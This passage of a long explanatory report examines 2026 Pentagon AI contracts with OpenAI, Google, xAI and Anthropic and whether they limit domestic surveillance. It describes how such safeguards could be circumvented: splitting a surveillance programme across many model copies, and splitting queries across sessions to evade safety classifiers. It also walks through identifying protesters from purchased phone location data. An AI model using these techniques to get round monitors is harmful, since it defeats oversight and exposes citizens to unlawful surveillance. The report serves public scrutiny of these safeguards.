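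A final sentence bars use for domestic law enforcement except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act "and other applicable law," so it too prohibits only what the law already prohibits. The Posse Comitatus Act limits the use of troops as police.

The words "mass domestic surveillance" do not appear in the published clause. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said the contract made a ban on such surveillance "a binding condition of use", but did not answer when Transformer asked where the ban appeared. When someone asked her on X whether the Pentagon could analyse commercial data at scale, she replied that it had "no legal authority to do this". That was wrong. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data and did not believe it needed a warrant. Mulligan also conceded that OpenAI could not stop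 an agency from buying data sets.

### Protests and the addition of 2 March

Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. OpenAI researcher Aidan McLaughlin posted on X that he did not think "this deal was worth it", and the post drew nearly 500,000 views, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store for the first time. Townhall reported a boycott campaign called QuitGPT and protests at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and London.

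Altman went back to Michael to rework the contract. On 2 March he told staff that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement. He said the company had been trying to calm things down, but that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI published two new sentences the same day.

The first sentence opens with a reference to applicable laws and then bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The ban omits the word "mass", so it is broader than OpenAI's own red line in that it covers surveillance of a single person. The reference to the law and the word "intentionally" weaken the ban.

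Tillipman thought the reference could either reinforce the ban or make it conditional on the law, and concluded from the rest of the deal that it left interpretation to the government. The word "intentionally" may mean the ban doesn't cover information about Americans that a model turns up while doing something else. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, a former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called the word a "get out of jail free card." James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, used a similar qualifier in 2013 when he told the Senate that the NSA did "not wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans, three months before Snowden's leaks showed that it did.

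According to the second sentence, the Pentagon understands the limit to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This improves on the first version, because it appears to rule out buying an American's phone locations and having a model follow that person's movements, which the first version probably allowed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the new language a significant improvement in its treatment of surveillance. It is also close to what Anthropic had reportedly asked for, so the Pentagon could evidently accept some limit on purchased data.

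But "deliberate" raises the same difficulty as "intentionally", and the published text does not define "surveillance". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would apply the word to building dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases. (Carson co-founded a political committee that gets some of its money from Anthropic.)

OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. Mulligan also named the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. If the Pentagon keeps to it, this may be the most useful limit, because it depends on who is using the model and not on how surveillance is defined. But it doesn't cover other parts of the Pentagon that might analyse data on Americans, and the affirmation is not in the contract language that OpenAI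 published. Carson did not believe it was in the contract. Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place".

### OpenAI's other safeguards

OpenAI replied more broadly to its critics that the contract's wording was only one of several protections. It would supply the models only through the cloud and run its own safety systems, so it could check for breaches and update its classifiers. Engineers with security clearances would work alongside the military, and cleared safety researchers would also be involved. OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

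Running the models in the cloud gives OpenAI far more control than Meta has over Llama. As a limit on use, cloud deployment is aimed at weapons, because OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. It does not prevent the models from being used to sort through purchased data, which can be done in the cloud.

The safety stack could do more, because it can block a request before any harm occurs. But the contract allows all lawful purposes, and Tillipman asked what would happen if the stack blocked a lawful request. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the stack but has not published the language that gives it this right. Altman told staff he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", which suggests that the company's control depends partly on its bargaining power. Understanding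 AI also noted that an agency could split a surveillance programme among many copies of a model, so that no single copy would have enough context to detect the surveillance.

Cleared staff might see the whole programme, but reporting a secret project would carry some risk to their careers, and perhaps of prosecution. The Pentagon employs more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilians. Altman also told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

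OpenAI responded to the fear that the government would change the rules by saying that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today". The published text gives a date for the directive on autonomous weapons but not for the surveillance laws, and its opening sentence refers only to "applicable law". Astral Codex Ten, whose anonymous contributors consulted an expert in national security law, called OpenAI's reading highly non-standard. Even if OpenAI is right, tying the contract to existing law would not have closed the gap on purchased data, because buying it was already legal in February. Only the 2 March wording addresses that gap.

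Terminating the contract is a weak remedy because it comes after the misuse, and it might not be available. Tillipman cited a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

### The contract papers

When Axios reported the 2 March wording, OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on it but not formally signed it. In September an OpenAI spokesperson, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the "signed agreement" reflected the company's red lines, including the one on mass domestic surveillance. His statement did not mention purchased data. The classified-network contract that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit is dated 27 February, three days before OpenAI published the addition, so it cannot show whether they signed the addition. In a 6 July letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026)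 complained that the Pentagon was withholding the contract terms and asked whether OpenAI's wording had changed between 28 February and 1 May.

Under the February contract, OpenAI engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including the regional and other commands that run operations. The contract's "System Oversight" section, which might explain what OpenAI can see or block, is fully redacted. The documents released so far on Google and xAI have no such section, but that may mean little because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts.

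Another released document, which bears on the safety stack, describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". Khlaaf thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". The Intercept also obtained a paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, that indicates OpenAI had agreed to a version of the contract with the same number. Evans said the document containing the phrase was an early draft, OpenAI had rejected the language and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it.

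The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers was marked as a draft. The Pentagon's account of the document changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer for the Pentagon first confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. Days after that, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and promised the "correct document", without giving a date. A Pentagon spokesman then said the phrase was not in any active contract with OpenAI. The 27 February contract has a section on mission models under the same heading, but the government redacted its text, so outsiders cannot check the denials. By early December there appeared to be no report that the Pentagon had released the promised document.

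## April to December 2026: Google's classified contract, and the limits that remain

Google published none of its Pentagon contract, although OpenAI published part of its own. On 27 April 2026 Google amended its existing agreement to put Gemini on classified networks, and the news site The Information reported some of the terms the next day. According to that report, the Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* cautioned that this phrase came from a single anonymous source. But the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reported that a Pentagon official had confirmed that the agreement contains "lawful use" language.

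The contract reportedly gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". It also requires Google to help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* contrasts this with OpenAI, which says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards. Some filters are reasonable to adjust, since one built for the public might stop a bomb-disposal team from asking about explosives. But no report mentions an exception for filters that block surveillance of Americans.

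### Does human oversight excuse mass surveillance?

According to Tom's Hardware, the contract states that the Pentagon should not use Gemini for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". A Google spokesperson used nearly the same words to describe company policy to the Washington Examiner, and called this position a consensus of the private and public sectors.

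The formula has two possible meanings. If the words about oversight apply only to weapons, Google has said it objects to all mass surveillance. If they apply to both items, mass surveillance is acceptable as long as people supervise it. American courts have read sentences with this structure both ways, sometimes applying a closing phrase only to the nearest item and sometimes to the whole list.

The phrase reads somewhat more naturally as applying only to weapons. Human control is the usual test for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's directive on them requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody in the dispute with Anthropic had proposed human oversight as a test for surveillance. But Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* took the phrase to cover both weapons and surveillance, and remarked that some people would object to such uses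 "oversight or not". If the phrase does cover both, the limit on surveillance would exclude almost nothing, because nearly every surveillance programme has human analysts.

Which reading is correct may not matter much in practice. "Should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's clause, and Google reportedly can't veto a use that the government considers lawful. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the deal for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

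### The staff letter and the drone contest

On the day Google amended the contract, more than 600 of its employees asked Pichai to refuse classified work. More than 20 of them were directors, senior directors or vice-presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They named lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as their main fears. They asked Google to refuse all classified work, not for better contract terms, because otherwise such uses could happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". According to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, the employees did not believe Google could monitor Gemini on classified networks, because these are air-gapped, meaning cut off from the internet.

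Anthropic's experience supports them. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. According to The Intercept, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News he did not know whether the company's tools played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. Of the four companies, Anthropic had fought hardest over how the Pentagon used its models. If Amodei could not find out about one of the most widely reported strikes of the war, he would be less likely to hear of a secret search through phone records.

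Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, answered the staff in a memo on 28 April. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that he wrote that Google had "proudly" worked with defence departments and would continue to do so, but did not directly confirm that the contract existed. Particle.news' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Work* reports that he repeated the line on surveillance and weapons, with the same ambiguity about oversight. The coverage includes no reply to the staff's main point, that Google would not be able to see what the Pentagon did.

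A Google spokesperson offered a different defence, saying the company was giving the Pentagon access to its ordinary commercial models through an API (which lets a customer's software send requests to a model), "including on Google infrastructure", and considered this a responsible approach. Running the models on its own machines could give Google some control, but not much if it must change the filters on request.

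Current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that staff had lost much of the leverage they had in 2018. About 4,000 people signed the Maven petition that year, which is consistent with their account. When Google dropped its list of excluded applications in 2025, staff also lost a written policy they could cite.

Google still had internal checks on military work. On 11 February it told the government that it was leaving a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to build technology that turns spoken commands into instructions for swarms of autonomous drones. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but internal records seen by Bloomberg showed that the withdrawal followed an ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported. So Google would still refuse some military work when the project was a specific tool close to a weapon. A general model like Gemini is harder to review because its use depends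 on what each analyst types.

### Eight companies and no published terms

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks with eight companies: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It described the permitted use as "lawful operational use". The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumed that the other seven had accepted the same terms as OpenAI. That seems unlikely for Google, given press reports three days earlier about its filters.

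xAI had already agreed in February to let the Pentagon use its Grok model in classified systems. The Pentagon reportedly went ahead despite concerns from several federal agencies, including the NSA, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, was worried about Grok's weak guardrails and the security of the networks. The Next Web found no apparent restrictions in xAI's deal.

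On 6 July Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements by 20 July. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies narrower terms that it had refused Anthropic. The answer would test the Pentagon's claim that a military supplier cannot set such limits. Several of her questions concerned the gap in the law. She asked whether the Pentagon buys bulk location data, whether it uses or plans to use AI to analyse such data, and whether the contracts allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance".

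Warren wrote to OpenAI in March, then put similar questions to the other seven companies in a second letter (Warren, 2026). She asked which queries, data and outputs their cleared staff could see inside a classified system that keeps its projects separate. She also asked whether a company could stop a use that crossed one of its red lines, or would only learn of it afterwards.

By early December there was no sign of a public reply from the Pentagon. Members of Congress were still seeking information in the autumn. A bipartisan Senate bill in October would create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. On 29 October the senior minority members of two House committees asked for a closed-door briefing on matters including AI vendor contracts, according to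 Wilkinson (2026) in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*.

### A narrower contract for the NSA

The NSA dealt with Anthropic differently from the rest of the Pentagon. It kept using Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, after Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk. In May, officials said the government and Anthropic were finalising a classified contract for the agency, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The contract left out "any lawful use" and was to include an exception barring use of the model on Americans' data. The White House wanted the contract to be a template for other companies.

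If the final text matches that description, Anthropic got more from the NSA than it had asked of the Pentagon in February, when it was reportedly willing to let the agency analyse FISA material. The officials said the spy agencies were comfortable with the limit because the law already restricts what they may collect on Americans. That explanation understates the concession, because collection under Section 702 legally brings in Americans' messages. A ban on using the model on any of Americans' data would cover those messages too, though an analyst often cannot tell whose data a file contains before opening it.

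The same New York Times report, from May, supports OpenAI's statement in March that its Pentagon contract did not cover the NSA. The published clauses did not show this. The newspaper reported that the NSA would need a separate deal to use OpenAI's models.

Other administration officials, however, were circulating draft policy language about the government's ability to use private technology without outside stipulations, according to Defense One (2026). In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." He did not say which companies he meant. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) pointed out that "access" might mean using a model through a company's service, running it inside a government system or only testing it for security. The New York Times had reported that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally,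 to test American military networks and look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. So Kosiba's remark is poor evidence of any plan to surveil Americans.

It does show that the agency wants a choice of suppliers, which would weaken any single company's bargaining position. Kosiba also said that people would always "double-, triple-check" that the NSA was complying with the law. Those people would presumably be NSA employees, checking against the law and the agency's own rules. By September, the NSA expected analysts to soon use AI to evaluate scattered pieces of information "much more quickly" than with current methods, which can take days or weeks (Defense One, 2026). Faster analysis would give those employees more to review.

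### The courts split over Anthropic

Anthropic challenged its two designations in separate courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had not acted because of a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a different statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude's continued use in Pentagon systems posed a national security risk covered by that law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

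The opinion also shows that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans" in its contracts. Warren had written to Hegseth in March that the Pentagon accepted such restrictions in July 2025. The Pentagon had therefore signed these terms, and it got rid of them by demanding new ones and then excluding Anthropic when it refused.

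The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to a November note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. But a supplier needs that ability to make its model refuse surveillance requests. OpenAI's safety stack gives it a similar ability, so the government could perhaps make the same argument against OpenAI in a dispute.

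The Pentagon has a fair case that it should be free to stop buying a product whose terms it dislikes, but excluding Claude from its contractors' systems goes further. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear it. Morse expected this because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

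The Pentagon has not found it easy to stop using Claude. On 6 March its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by early September. In late October it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement, according to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026).

### The four companies compared

| Company | Limit on surveilling Americans | Where the limit appears | Is the text public? | Who can check or enforce it |
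|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No mass domestic surveillance; no tracking of a person's location without consent; reportedly no NSA use on Americans' data | Usage policy and government contracts | Policy yes, contracts no | Anthropic can refuse a contract, but seems to see little of classified use |
| OpenAI | No intentional domestic surveillance of U.S. persons, including deliberate tracking with purchased data | Contract wording announced on 2 March | Excerpts only; no signed copy of the 2 March wording | OpenAI, through its safety stack, cleared staff and right to terminate |
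| Google | "Should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance, perhaps only where human oversight is lacking | Contract, according to press reports | No | Mainly the Pentagon; Google reportedly has no veto and must adjust filters |
| xAI | None reported beyond the law | Not known | No | Apparently only the Pentagon |

### A million phones and a protest

Suppose an analyst in a Pentagon office outside the NSA buys location records for a million phones in an American city and asks a model to find out who attended a protest. The model could write a short program that picks out every phone within a few blocks of the protest while it was happening, then looks up where each of those phones is overnight. That usually gives a home address, which makes a name easy to find.

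The Pentagon already has a platform that combines the necessary parts. Toh and Mullins describe how its Maven Smart System, which Palantir owns and the military uses for targeting, holds information from data brokers alongside language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. There is no public evidence that anyone has used it on an American protest, but *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (Patel, 2026) warns that the Pentagon could use commercial language models against Americans.

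Under current practice the analyst can buy the records without a warrant. Searching them for protesters is legally riskier, because the Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. The Act has an exception for authorised law enforcement activity. A Pentagon lawyer might decide that the exception applied, and people outside a classified network would be unlikely to hear of the decision in time to challenge it.

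Anthropic's rules forbid the search. It is close to the example Amodei gave in February, and the usage policy's ban on tracking people's locations without their consent would cover it even if the analyst bought far fewer records. But if the analyst used Claude through a contractor's platform on a classified network, Anthropic might learn of the search only after the model refused and someone complained.

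OpenAI's contract also appears to forbid it, provided that the two sides signed the wording of 2 March, because the analyst is acting deliberately and the wording explicitly mentions commercially acquired information. The Pentagon could argue that identifying people at a single event is not "tracking" or "monitoring", but it would be harder to argue that it is not "surveillance", which is also on the list. OpenAI's classifiers would have a fair chance of catching an analyst who asked outright for the names of protesters, but less chance of catching one who asked which phones were inside a set of coordinates on a Saturday afternoon and, in a separate session, where those phones were at 3 a.m.

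With Gemini, the search may well count as domestic mass surveillance, which Google says should not happen. The Pentagon could answer that the search was lawful and had some human oversight, because an analyst had ordered it and would read the results. If a filter still blocked the request, the Pentagon could ask Google to change the filter. With Grok, the only public standard is "lawful operational use", so whether the search was allowed would depend on how the Pentagon's lawyer read the Privacy Act.
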